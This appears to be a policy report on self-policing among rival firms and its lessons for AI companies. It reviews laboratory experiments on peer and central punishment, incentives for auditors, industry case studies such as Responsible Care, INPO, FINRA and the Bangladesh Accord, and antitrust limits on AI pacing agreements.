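Small fines still have some effect in the laboratory. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011), in *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, a draft of the 2014 article on cheap and expensive penalties, compared two rates of fine in groups of five. A player gained 12 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. The higher fine took 0.8 tokens for every token kept, or 16 from a player who kept everything, and players who faced it contributed about 95% of their tokens. The lower fine took at most 8, so free riding was still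 profitable. Groups that voted for the lower fine contributed more than groups without penalties, but the increase was too small to cover the cost of the scheme.

### Punishing one another

Members can also punish each other without an inspector or a central fund. In theory, this peer punishment shouldn't work among selfish players in a game with a known end. Punishing someone in the last round costs money and achieves nothing, so nobody would do it. The same reasoning applies to the round before, and so on back to the first.

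In Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's experiments, published in 2000 and 2002, high contributors punished free riders even though they had to pay to do so, and contributions rose. The 2002 paper called this behavior altruistic punishment.

It is less clear that the players gained from punishment. Fehr and Williams report that punishment in the 2000 experiment cost about as much as the extra cooperation was worth, while Botelho and colleagues recalculated and found an overall loss. Punishment is expensive because both the punisher and the target lose money. Suppose a player in the four-player game spends 4 tokens to take 12 from a free rider, who then starts contributing 20 tokens a round. The group loses 16 tokens at once and gains 12 in each later round, so it gains overall only if the free rider keeps contributing for at least two rounds.

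Whether punishment pays off therefore depends on the length of the game. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) compared short and long games. According to Fehr and Williams, players in the ten-round version would have earned more in every round without punishment. In the longer version, punishment paid off because once contributions were high, the threat of it was usually enough to keep them there.

AI companies expect to deal with each other for years, which favours peer punishment. But if they punish a rival by racing, the early rounds could be much more dangerous than those in a laboratory experiment.

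#### Punishing the cooperators

Some players punish people who contribute more than average, which economists call antisocial punishment. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game in 16 cities and found large differences between societies. *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016) cites this study among others as evidence that groups with more antisocial punishment contribute less.

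Revenge seems to explain part of the punishment of high contributors. *State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2011) reports that more than half of this punishment in earlier experiments came just after the punisher had been penalized. Most experiments conceal who imposed each penalty, so low contributors apparently assume a high contributor was responsible and punish one in return.

AI companies would usually know which rival had punished them. Nikiforakis (2008) found that when players could see who had punished them and retaliate immediately, they became less willing to punish free riders and contributions no longer rose. In a later experiment by Kamei and his coauthors, players who knew who had punished them cooperated at least as well as those who didn't. The two experiments gave players different opportunities to retaliate, so they don't settle how rival companies would behave.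 A developer that publicly accused a competitor of skipping tests would at least have to expect scrutiny of its own tests.

### What groups will pay for a central authority

Punishment by a central authority stops members from taking revenge on each other directly, and a rule can require the authority to penalise only free riders. But someone has to fund the authority even when no members cheat.

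Markussen and his coauthors asked groups to vote every four rounds between two of three options: no punishment, peer punishment, and a central fine that the computer imposed automatically. The central fine carried a fixed cost of 2 or 8 tokens per player per round. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in a later version of *State or Nature?*, let groups choose between peer punishment and central punishment, which had a fixed cost of 0 or 5 tokens. In both experiments, full cooperation would raise each player's earnings from 20 tokens to 40, so selfish players should have preferred an effective central fine at any of these costs.

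| Fixed cost per player per round | Groups choosing central over peer punishment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86% of all votes (Kamei and colleagues) |
| 2 | 57% in the final vote (Markussen and colleagues) |
| 5 | 28% of all votes (Kamei and colleagues) |
| 8 | About a third in the final vote (Markussen and colleagues) |

The figures for costs of 2 and 8 tokens are for the fine that was large enough to deter free riding.

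Groups had good reason to avoid the more expensive schemes, because peer punishment worked better than theory predicts. In the second half of Markussen's experiment, the gains from peer punishment exceeded its cost in every version, while the gains from central fines did so only when the scheme was cheap and the fine was large enough to deter. In Kamei's experiment, players' average earnings rose from 31.1 tokens the first time their group used peer punishment to 36.6 the last time. High contributors received less than 8% of the punishment.

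These players were students in Copenhagen and at Brown University in the United States. Markussen and his coauthors expected their Danish students to be among the better cooperators by international standards. In a place where antisocial punishment is common, a group might be willing to pay more for a central authority.

Voting can also keep hostile members from setting the rules. Kamei's groups voted on what the central fine would penalise and how large it would be. About 13% of individual votes favoured fining people for contributing, and players who had punished high contributors in an earlier phase were more likely to vote this way. But only about 2% of group decisions imposed such a fine, roughly the share expected if five players voted independently and the majority decided. Under peer punishment, a single hostile player can punish cooperators without anyone's agreement. Among groups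 that fined free riding, about 90% chose a fine large enough to make it unprofitable.

In an experiment by Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), players could pay in advance into a pool used to punish free riders, or wait and punish them individually. When each player could choose between the two methods, the pool was more popular, according to Kamei and colleagues. Payments into the pool were voluntary, so the arrangement was closer to a subscription for a shared inspector than to a tax. In some versions, players who hadn't helped to punish others were also punished, which is one way to discourage players from leaving others to pay for enforcement.

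Central punishment was also slightly more popular in Fehr and Williams's experiment, where players could move between groups. After the first few rounds, about 55% chose the group with an elected punisher, and the other 45% chose peer punishment. In both groups, each player first privately entered a number for how much everyone should contribute, and members then saw the average. When the experimenters removed this step from both groups, the share choosing the elected punisher rose to 70%. Members who agree on what a rule requires may therefore need a central authority less.

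An inspector's salary would be a minor expense for AI companies. Delayed releases and the risk of leaking trade secrets are much larger burdens, and the laboratory results suggest that reducing them would win more support than promising severe penalties. Peer punishment wouldn't avoid all of these burdens either, because companies would still need a way to find out who had cheated.

### When the monitor makes mistakes

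Players in the experiments above knew exactly what everyone had contributed. Nicklisch and his coauthors tested what happens when this information is unreliable. Each of their 30 populations had ten ordinary players and one authority. Every four rounds, the ordinary players chose between a group with no punishment, one with peer punishment and one where only the authority could punish.

The players had 20 tokens a round, and the experimenters multiplied each group's pot by 1.6. They gave everyone a report of each member's contribution. Depending on the version, a report was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, and an incorrect report gave some other amount at random. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. The authority had no better information than anyone else. Its pay rose with its members' contributions, and the members paid for its punishments.

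The researchers worked out the smallest penalty that would deter free riding. If a group of *c* players aims for a contribution of $\bar g$, reports are right with probability λ and a player's reported contribution is *s*, below the target, the player must lose

$$F = \frac{10c-16}{c\,(11\lambda-1)}\,(\bar g-s)$$

In a group of ten that aims for full contributions, a member reported as contributing nothing must lose 16.8 tokens if the reports are always right, 18.9 if they are right 90% of the time, and 37.3 if they are right half the time.

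These penalties also fall on honest players whenever a report understates what they gave. If reports were 90% accurate, a player who always contributed everything would lose about 1 token a round. At 50% accuracy, the player would lose about 10 tokens, plus more than 3 for their share of the cost of punishing. Since full cooperation is worth only 12 tokens per player, a group that enforced it at 50% accuracy would end up poorer than one that never cooperated. The authority couldn't have afforded that enforcement anyway, because the experiment capped its spending at 3 tokens per member.

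The table gives average contributions over the whole experiment, with average earnings in brackets. Earnings include 3 extra tokens a round that players could keep or use for punishment.

| Reports correct | No punishment | Peer punishment | Central punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.8 (26.1) | 18.4 (31.6) | 14.4 (29.2) |
| 90% | 4.7 (25.5) | 16.6 (28.8) | 14.8 (27.9) |
| 50% | 4.0 (25.4) | 9.8 (25.9) | 9.0 (25.7) |

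Players under peer punishment earned 5.5 tokens more than those without punishment when the reports were all accurate, but only 0.5 more when half were wrong. Selection may explain part of these gaps, because players chose their own groups.

At least about two-thirds of players started in the group without punishment, and most later moved to one of the other two. When reports were 100% accurate, peer punishment was the most common choice over the whole experiment. At 90% accuracy, the three groups attracted similar numbers. At 50%, the group without punishment was the most popular overall, although choices in the last four rounds did not differ significantly from an even three-way split.

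Players tended to leave groups that punished high contributors. When reports of contributions were 90% accurate, a player who contributed everything received on average 0.48 points of punishment from peers and 0.27 from an authority. Peers punished low reported contributions more than deterrence required, even though they paid for it themselves, while authorities stayed close to the minimum. When reports were wrong, the harsher punishment from peers hurt cooperators more.

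When information was imperfect, central punishment became the most popular choice only if the authority was careful. Nicklisch and colleagues classed an authority as good if it punished people with above-average reports less often than peer punishers in the same population did. Good authorities attracted more players than either alternative at both 90% and 50% accuracy, and their members tended to stay. With perfect information, peer punishment was more popular than even good authorities.

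Nobody knows how accurate audits of advanced AI models are. An auditor might wrongly conclude that a safe model is dangerous, or miss a danger that appears only under unusual conditions. If a scheme fined companies based on such judgments, careful members might be fined unfairly and leave. Automatic penalties would be safer if they applied only to breaches that an auditor can establish reliably, such as refusing access or releasing a model before the agreed tests. Companies could then obey every enforceable rule and still build something dangerous, but the auditor could publish its less certain findings without imposing fines.

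### Who checks the monitor?

An auditor also needs a reason to look for problems. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which the government pays private regulators and requires AI companies to use them. A high-quality regulator gives up 1 unit of profit to invest in better tools and staff, and detects unsafe behaviour 60% of the time. A low-quality regulator saves the money and detects nothing. Companies can see which kind they face before they decide whether to be safe.

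One way to pay regulators is a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. The other is what Bova and his coauthors call a vigilant incentive: the government pays every regulator, but takes the money back if it later finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, a regulator's profit per company is:

| How companies behave | Bounty: high quality | Bounty: low quality | Vigilant: high quality | Vigilant: low quality |
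|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A regulator paid a bounty for catching unsafe companies always does better by spending less on oversight. A bounty above about 1.7 would make high-quality oversight profitable as long as companies were always unsafe, but it would stop working once they adapted, because a good regulator deters unsafe behaviour and then has nobody to catch and earns nothing. The regulator then cuts back, and companies start taking risks again.

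The vigilant incentive avoids this by paying for deterrence. If companies are safe only when a high-quality regulator is watching, the regulator earns 0.2 by investing and nothing otherwise. But when companies are safe regardless, as in the last row of the table, a regulator that doesn't invest keeps the full 1.2 because there are no unsafe companies for it to miss. In the simulations, some regulators therefore become complacent, and unsafe behaviour returns from time to time.

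Stricter monitoring isn't always better in this model either. Averaged over a wide range of possible risks, companies' choices come closest to maximising their combined payoffs when the detection rate is about 60%. A much higher rate makes them slow down even when the risks are low. As in the earlier models from Han's group, this conclusion undervalues caution if most of the harm falls on the public. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large harms to others would justify more generous incentives.

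The vigilant incentive works only if someone finds the failures that regulators miss, so the government still needs its own capacity to monitor AI companies. A voluntary standards body could look for missed failures by having a second team repeat a random sample of audits. It could pay auditors the same fee whatever they found, but withhold it if the second team discovered a serious problem that the first team should have caught.

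The model assigns each company to a regulator, so it leaves out the most obvious conflict of interest. Under the White House Accord, each company picks its own auditor, and it will probably prefer one that causes little trouble. If the company also pays, the auditor risks losing a client whenever it reports bad news.

The deterrence calculation applies to auditors too. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $10 million in future profits from a client who would leave after a critical report. If a cover-up has a 20% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to outweigh those profits. A small auditing firm or nonprofit couldn't pay that, but the risk of losing its reputation with other clients might still deter it.

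A standards body could remove much of this conflict by assigning auditors itself, paying them from members' pooled fees, and barring companies from dismissing their auditors during a fixed term. An evaluator that refuses payment, as METR does, removes only part of the conflict, because it still needs the company to grant access. Even with pooled fees, auditors would not be fully independent if member companies controlled the body's board and could vote to cut its budget.

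## What happened when competing firms and resource users policed themselves?

Industries and communities have run shared monitors for decades, and the members often controlled the budget. These records are harder to interpret than experiments because the members were not randomly assigned, but the members had far more at stake than experimental subjects playing for a few tokens. The table compares five cases.

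| Case | What started it | Who joined | Who inspected | Heaviest penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (American chemical companies) | Gas leak at Bhopal, 1984 | Members of one trade association | At first, each company itself; outside auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Pollution fell no faster than at non-members; possibly fewer accidents |
| INPO (American nuclear power) | Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Every operator | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | Loss of insurance, or a report to the regulator | Large improvement, but no comparison group |
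| FINRA (American brokers) | Securities laws of the 1930s | Every broker serving the public, by law | FINRA staff | Expulsion from the business | Many penalties, but some huge frauds went unnoticed |
| Bangladesh Accord (clothing brands) | Rana Plaza collapse, 2013 | More than 200 brands | Engineers working for the Accord | Arbitration for brands, lost orders for factories | Factories fixed most hazards |
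| Shared forests, fisheries and irrigation | Risk of overuse | Local users | Users, or guards who answer to them | Fines that rise with repeated offences | Mixed; better where users monitor |

### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry suffered, because most of the public did not distinguish between companies. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

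The scheme had more than 100 recommended practices but set no limits on pollution. Its pollution code called for continuing reductions but let each company decide their size, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

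King and Lenox tested the scheme on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They used the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1987 to 1996. For plant *i* in year *t*, they added up the pounds of each chemical, $e_{cit}$, weighted by its toxicity, $w_c$:

$$E_{it}=\sum_c w_c\,e_{cit}$$

A pound of arsenic, for example, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the emissions expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business.

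Companies were more likely to join if they were large, were well known or mainly made chemicals. This makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than comparable ones were also more likely to join, and after 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter test, based on companies that joined or left during the period, found no clear effect in either direction. There were few such companies, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

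The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could still point to progress. But non-members sped up their reductions after 1990, while members continued at roughly their old pace. A report covering only the members would probably have made the scheme look successful.

Members' slower improvement could be a selection effect. Companies that find pollution hard to reduce may join to learn from others, and they would improve slowly with or without the scheme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this effect by looking at each company's other plants. Suppose political pressure in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical more willing to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, so any change in its pollution is better evidence of membership's effect.

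Using data from 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction on average, and their final estimate was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. The method assumes that pressure on one plant doesn't affect pollution at another. The scheme would look better than it was if Dow copied New Jersey's cleaner processes in Louisiana, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest production there.

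Membership might make a company less careful because, after an accident, it can argue that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox also describe the scheme as a "smoke screen" that made companies look alike, so campaigners and customers found it harder to put pressure on the worst ones.

The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes an analysis by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran in which members had between 0.66 and 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year than non-members from 1988 to 2001. The estimate depended on the statistical method, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis for 1995 to 2010, they found no significant effect. If the early benefit was real, it may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers,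 whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

#### Expulsion and certification

*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) summarises Lenox and Jennifer Nash's comparison of four trade association schemes, covering more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier companies tended to join at least one scheme, and cleaner ones tended to join another. The schemes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox and Nash infer that the threat of expulsion kept bad companies from applying. This is plausible, but the four schemes differ in many other ways, and expelling a few bad members may also be easier when the rest are careful.

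Responsible Care added outside checks later. In 1996 it began sending teams from other chemical companies to review members' management. Two years later, a campaign group asked plants for safety and environmental information that the scheme required them to share, and only 25% were able and willing to provide it. From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditor and recertified every three years.

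Certification seems to have made little difference. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared changes in accident rates between members and non-members at 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports the same for emissions at 821 plants. Serious accidents are rare enough that the first study could have missed a modest improvement. Another possible reason is that, under the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification*, the auditor decides whether a company's management system conforms to the specification, and a company can have excellent procedures for setting targets but still set easy ones.

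The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that the council's members had cut emissions of hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that auditors visit nearly 1,200 plants. Without the same figures for non-members, nobody can tell whether Responsible Care contributed to the reduction.

### INPO: private ratings and a powerful regulator

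In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every American nuclear operator joined. In a set of slides, James Ellis, who later ran INPO, attributed its success to factors including a shared crisis, a strong leader in Bill Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory.

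Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant to watch how people work. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who can recognize a badly run control room and bring good ideas back to their own. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

The public doesn't see INPO's ratings, but other companies' chief executives do. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives must attend a meeting where INPO discusses its evaluations, and that those with poorly performing plants have to answer for them. INPO therefore gets the attention of the person at each company who can order expensive repairs. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant in Michigan but was less sure about one of its coal plants.

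Embarrassment worked partly because the executives knew that another meltdown at any plant could have closed all of them. Most utilities were also regional monopolies at the time, so they lost no customers by helping one another run their reactors better.

#### Insurers as monitors

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that the utilities own, also requires the operators it insures to belong to INPO and considers their INPO ratings when it sets premiums. A utility that left INPO to avoid criticism would therefore have trouble insuring its plants.

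Insurance can also make companies less careful because the insurer pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a safety measure lowers the annual chance of a $1 billion loss from 0.3% to 0.1%. This saves whoever bears the loss an average of $2 million a year. A fully insured company with a flat premium gains nothing by adopting the measure. If the insurer inspects the plant and lowers the annual premium by $2 million, the company will adopt the measure if it costs less than that per year.

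According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurers can also reduce losses by making customers pay part of each one, refusing to insure careless companies, or funding safety research. But they have underpriced policies to win market share, and have encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information that could be used against them in court. A mutual insurer that covers a whole industry has less reason to undercut its competitors. Its members also pay for one another's accidents, so they have a financial reason to want the worst plant inspected properly.

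#### What INPO can take credit for

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can shut a plant, also backed INPO. King and Lenox note that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered one of the two plants to close. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised the plant for years without getting the company to fix it, and the NRC shut it in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then condemned the company's management in a letter that reached its directors, and its two most senior executives soon left.

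Nuclear plants became much more reliable. In 1980 the average American reactor produced less than 60% of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, compared with about 90% in the early 2000s. Serious incidents also became much rarer. But the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and in the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets, which made an idle reactor more expensive for its owner. Every operator belonged to INPO, so researchers can't separate its effect from these other causes by comparing members with non-members.

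There is good evidence that INPO found problems and made sure executives heard about them, but much weaker evidence on how many accidents it prevented. Its reviewers also missed at least one serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water.

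### FINRA: membership by law

INPO's founders had to persuade companies to join, but federal law requires almost every American broker that deals with the public to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for Hassabis's proposed AI body. FINRA took its present form in 2007, but its main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), dates from 1939.

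FINRA writes rules, examines its members' books and brings cases against those that break the rules. It can fine firms, order them to repay customers, and suspend or bar individuals. It can also expel a firm, which then can no longer deal with the public. In its largest fine, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million in 2021 for misleading customers and for outages, among other failings. This was about 6% of the company's revenue in the previous year.

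The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can step in if FINRA fails to do its job. The Cato Institute notes that NASD worked under the same kind of control. FINRA is therefore closer to a government regulator that the industry pays for than to a voluntary scheme.

In the 1990s NASD was too close to the dealers it regulated. *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) reported that dealers in many heavily traded shares hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to enforce its rules against the dealers and that they had too much influence over it. NASD then separated its regulatory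 work from running the market and gave outsiders more seats on its board.

FINRA later mishandled several warnings about Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. Its own 2009 review found that the warnings dated back to 2003 and that staff did not pursue them properly, partly because they doubted that FINRA's rules covered the product. FINRA also regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage but missed his even larger fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business outside FINRA's authority. The SEC had authority over that business and received detailed complaints, but it missed the fraud too, so a government supervisor doesn't guarantee competent inspection.

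These scandals are weak evidence about ordinary misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public register and found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Around a third of those were repeat offenders. FINRA's penalties don't remove everyone who cheats customers, but the register can't show how many more advisers would cheat if FINRA didn't exist.

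### Bangladesh: a binding contract and a company-led rival

On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Managers had ordered them back to work the day after large cracks appeared. At least two of the factories inside had been audited under a voluntary industry code, but those audits did not cover the building's structural safety.

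In 2012 the clothing company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo had agreed with trade unions on a stronger scheme with independent inspections, but it needed four companies to take effect and no others had signed. Within weeks of the collapse, dozens of companies joined a similar but broader agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The four-company minimum had not been enough to attract companies before the disaster made refusal embarrassing.

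More than 200 brands eventually signed the Accord, most of them European. It covered about 1,600 factories and rested on three commitments:

- Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their reports.
- If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it.
- Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its promises, and ask a court to enforce the result.

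Two unions used the third power against two brands. Both cases settled, and in January 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to repair factories.

Several large North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, refused to sign, citing the risk of lawsuits. They instead founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which covered several hundred factories. It also inspected buildings, published results and cut off factories that made too little progress. But companies and outside directors they had chosen ran it, and unions had no comparable power to take a brand to arbitration.

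By the end of 2018, the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of the required repairs, compared with about 90% for the Accord. These figures don't show that the Accord's binding contract led to more repairs, but they don't rule out that it was needed, because each scheme counted its own repairs, many factories supplied brands in both, and the Alliance might have been less strict without the Accord to compete with. The contract's clearest advantage was that unions could use it to make brands pay.

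However, a company-led scheme can have real effects. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with the Alliance to randomly select which of 84 factories would face early enforcement of a law on worker safety committees. The selected factories complied better, and their safety indicators improved somewhat. The random selection rules out selection effects, which is rare in research on self-policing. But the study tested enforcement of the committee law, not the structural repairs that were the main purpose of both schemes.

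The Accord improved buildings but also left some dangers unaddressed. In 2017 a boiler exploded at a factory that the Accord covered, killing 13 people. The Accord's inspections did not include boilers at the time.

### Forests, fisheries and irrigation

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation canals, some of them for centuries. She found that some communities had failed, while others had preserved the resource without state control or division into private property. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin a shared resource without one or the other.

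In the lasting cases, the monitors were users or answered to them, and they often had a personal reason to do the job well. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of the money. In some irrigation systems, farmers took turns with the water. The next farmer in line was waiting at the canal and would notice if the previous one ran over time, so monitoring took almost no extra effort.

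Penalties usually started small and rose with repeated offences. A small fine can be enough in a village because it shows other users that someone noticed the offence, and it lets a farmer who took water in an emergency return to good standing. It also reassures the others that they are not alone in obeying the rules, which matters to people who cooperate only if others do.

*Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (Gibson, Williams and Ostrom, 2005) tested how much monitoring mattered in 178 groups of forest users in several countries. Groups that regularly checked for rule-breaking tended to have forests in better condition, whether or not they were formally organised or depended heavily on the forest. But people may also be more willing to patrol a forest that is still worth protecting.

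*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) connected the laboratory games directly with a real resource. The study covered 49 groups in the Bale region of Ethiopia, each managing its own part of a forest. The 679 participants played a public goods game in pairs, and the researchers classified them in much the same way as the students in Zurich.

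On average, about a third of a group's members were conditional cooperators, but some groups had none and in others they were a large majority. Groups with more conditional cooperators had more young trees per hectare, a sign that a forest is regenerating. Their members also spent more time patrolling the forest, which suggests that conditional cooperators protected the trees partly by catching people who broke the rules.

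The researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, such as distance from a market, but they could not randomly assign cooperative people to forests. Members of a well-run group may instead have become conditional cooperators because they saw others keep the rules. The study still gives some reason to think that behaviour in these games reflects how people treat a resource they depend on.

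### Does self-policing need a threat?

A common explanation is that industries police themselves only to avoid something worse. Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. Andrew King's Tuck School of Business essay, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, argues that successful schemes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

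The threat of regulation may have different effects on whether firms join a voluntary program and whether they follow its rules. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American factories under an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. They found that factories were more likely to report themselves when regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them.

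Their later paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), asked whether factories that promised to police themselves then complied better with the law on air pollution. Those under heavy surveillance were more likely to do so. Factories that promised under an explicit threat of penalties were less likely to follow through than those that promised without one, and factories with a poor record were also less likely to follow through. Frequent inspection therefore seems to help, while threatening a particular company may produce a promise it doesn't intend to keep. Both findings are observational, so the companies that faced threats may simply have been the least willing to comply.

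The other cases don't fit the simple version of the explanation either. Chemical companies adopted Responsible Care because they feared stricter laws after Bhopal, but members did not reduce pollution faster. The EPA itself ran 33/50, a voluntary pollution scheme, and Li and colleagues list several papers that found it effective and several that did not.

Self-policing can also work without much fear of a regulator. Most of the pressure on clothing brands came from unions, campaigners and customers abroad, since the government of Bangladesh had done little to enforce its building rules. Some of the communities Ostrom studied governed themselves for centuries with little government help, though many relied on the state to recognise their right to keep outsiders away.

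In every case where behaviour clearly improved, members faced outside pressure from a regulator, an insurer, a union or neighbours. This pressure seems to work best when someone competent checks the results and members can't escape the pressure just by joining the scheme. Responsible Care met neither condition for its first 15 years, and its later audits provided only part of the competent checking it needed.

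### Selection, and the cases nobody hears about

Selection effects differ across the schemes. Dirtier chemical companies joined Responsible Care, so simply comparing members with non-members makes the scheme look worse than it was. In Bangladesh, both schemes covered factories that supplied Western brands. These factories probably had better buildings and more money for repairs than the small workshops outside the schemes, so comparing the two groups would make the schemes look better than they were. INPO and FINRA cover everyone in their industries, which avoids selection into membership but leaves no non-members for comparison.

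The cases are a selected sample, because schemes that collapse early leave few records. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the American commission that investigated the disaster asked INPO's leaders to explain how their industry had changed. The Oil & Gas Journal presented INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Nobody would have sought advice from a scheme that had collapsed after two years. The 2012 agreement on Bangladeshi factories is remembered mainly because a disaster led to its successor.

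Ostrom's work suffers less from this problem because she included failures, such as Turkish fisheries where competing groups of fishers never agreed on rules. But even her list over-represents resources that survived long enough for someone to study them. Well-known successes can therefore show that self-policing is possible and suggest how it works, but they can't show how often an industry that tries it will succeed.

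## Does competition law allow rivals to oversee one another?

Self-policing has worked partly because competitors applied pressure together, as when companies in the Bangladesh Accord boycotted factories that refused to make repairs. Joint action by rivals is suspect under competition law, known as antitrust law in the United States, because companies that agree not to compete can raise prices or stop improving their products. A safety purpose doesn't remove this risk. Customers lose the benefits of competition even if the companies are sincere, and companies that just want to avoid competing have a reason to claim that they are protecting the public.

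American and European law probably allow most forms of shared oversight if companies design them carefully. The legally riskiest form is a pacing agreement, in which AI developers jointly slow down until safety research catches up. No court or competition authority appears to have ruled on one.

### American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, describes two ways in which judges decide what is unreasonable:

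- They condemn some agreements outright, without examining their effects. Lawyers call these agreements illegal per se. They include price fixing, dividing up markets and cutting output purely to limit competition.
- They judge most others under the rule of reason, which means examining why the companies made the agreement and weighing its benefits to competition against the harm.

A shared safety test can have a strong defence under the rule of reason because it helps customers compare models, which gives companies a reason to compete on safety. An agreement is much harder to defend on the ground that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected this defence and held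 that only Congress can make exceptions to the policy of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

Judges usually apply the rule of reason to standard-setting too, but they know that a standards committee may be full of competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, which they said was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the steel makers had no immunity from antitrust law, although they had broken none of the association's rules.

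The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures and standards bodies under the rule of reason. If they notify the government in time, they also pay only actual damages when they lose a case, instead of the usual triple damages. Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. For standards work, it covers the standards body but not the companies that take part.

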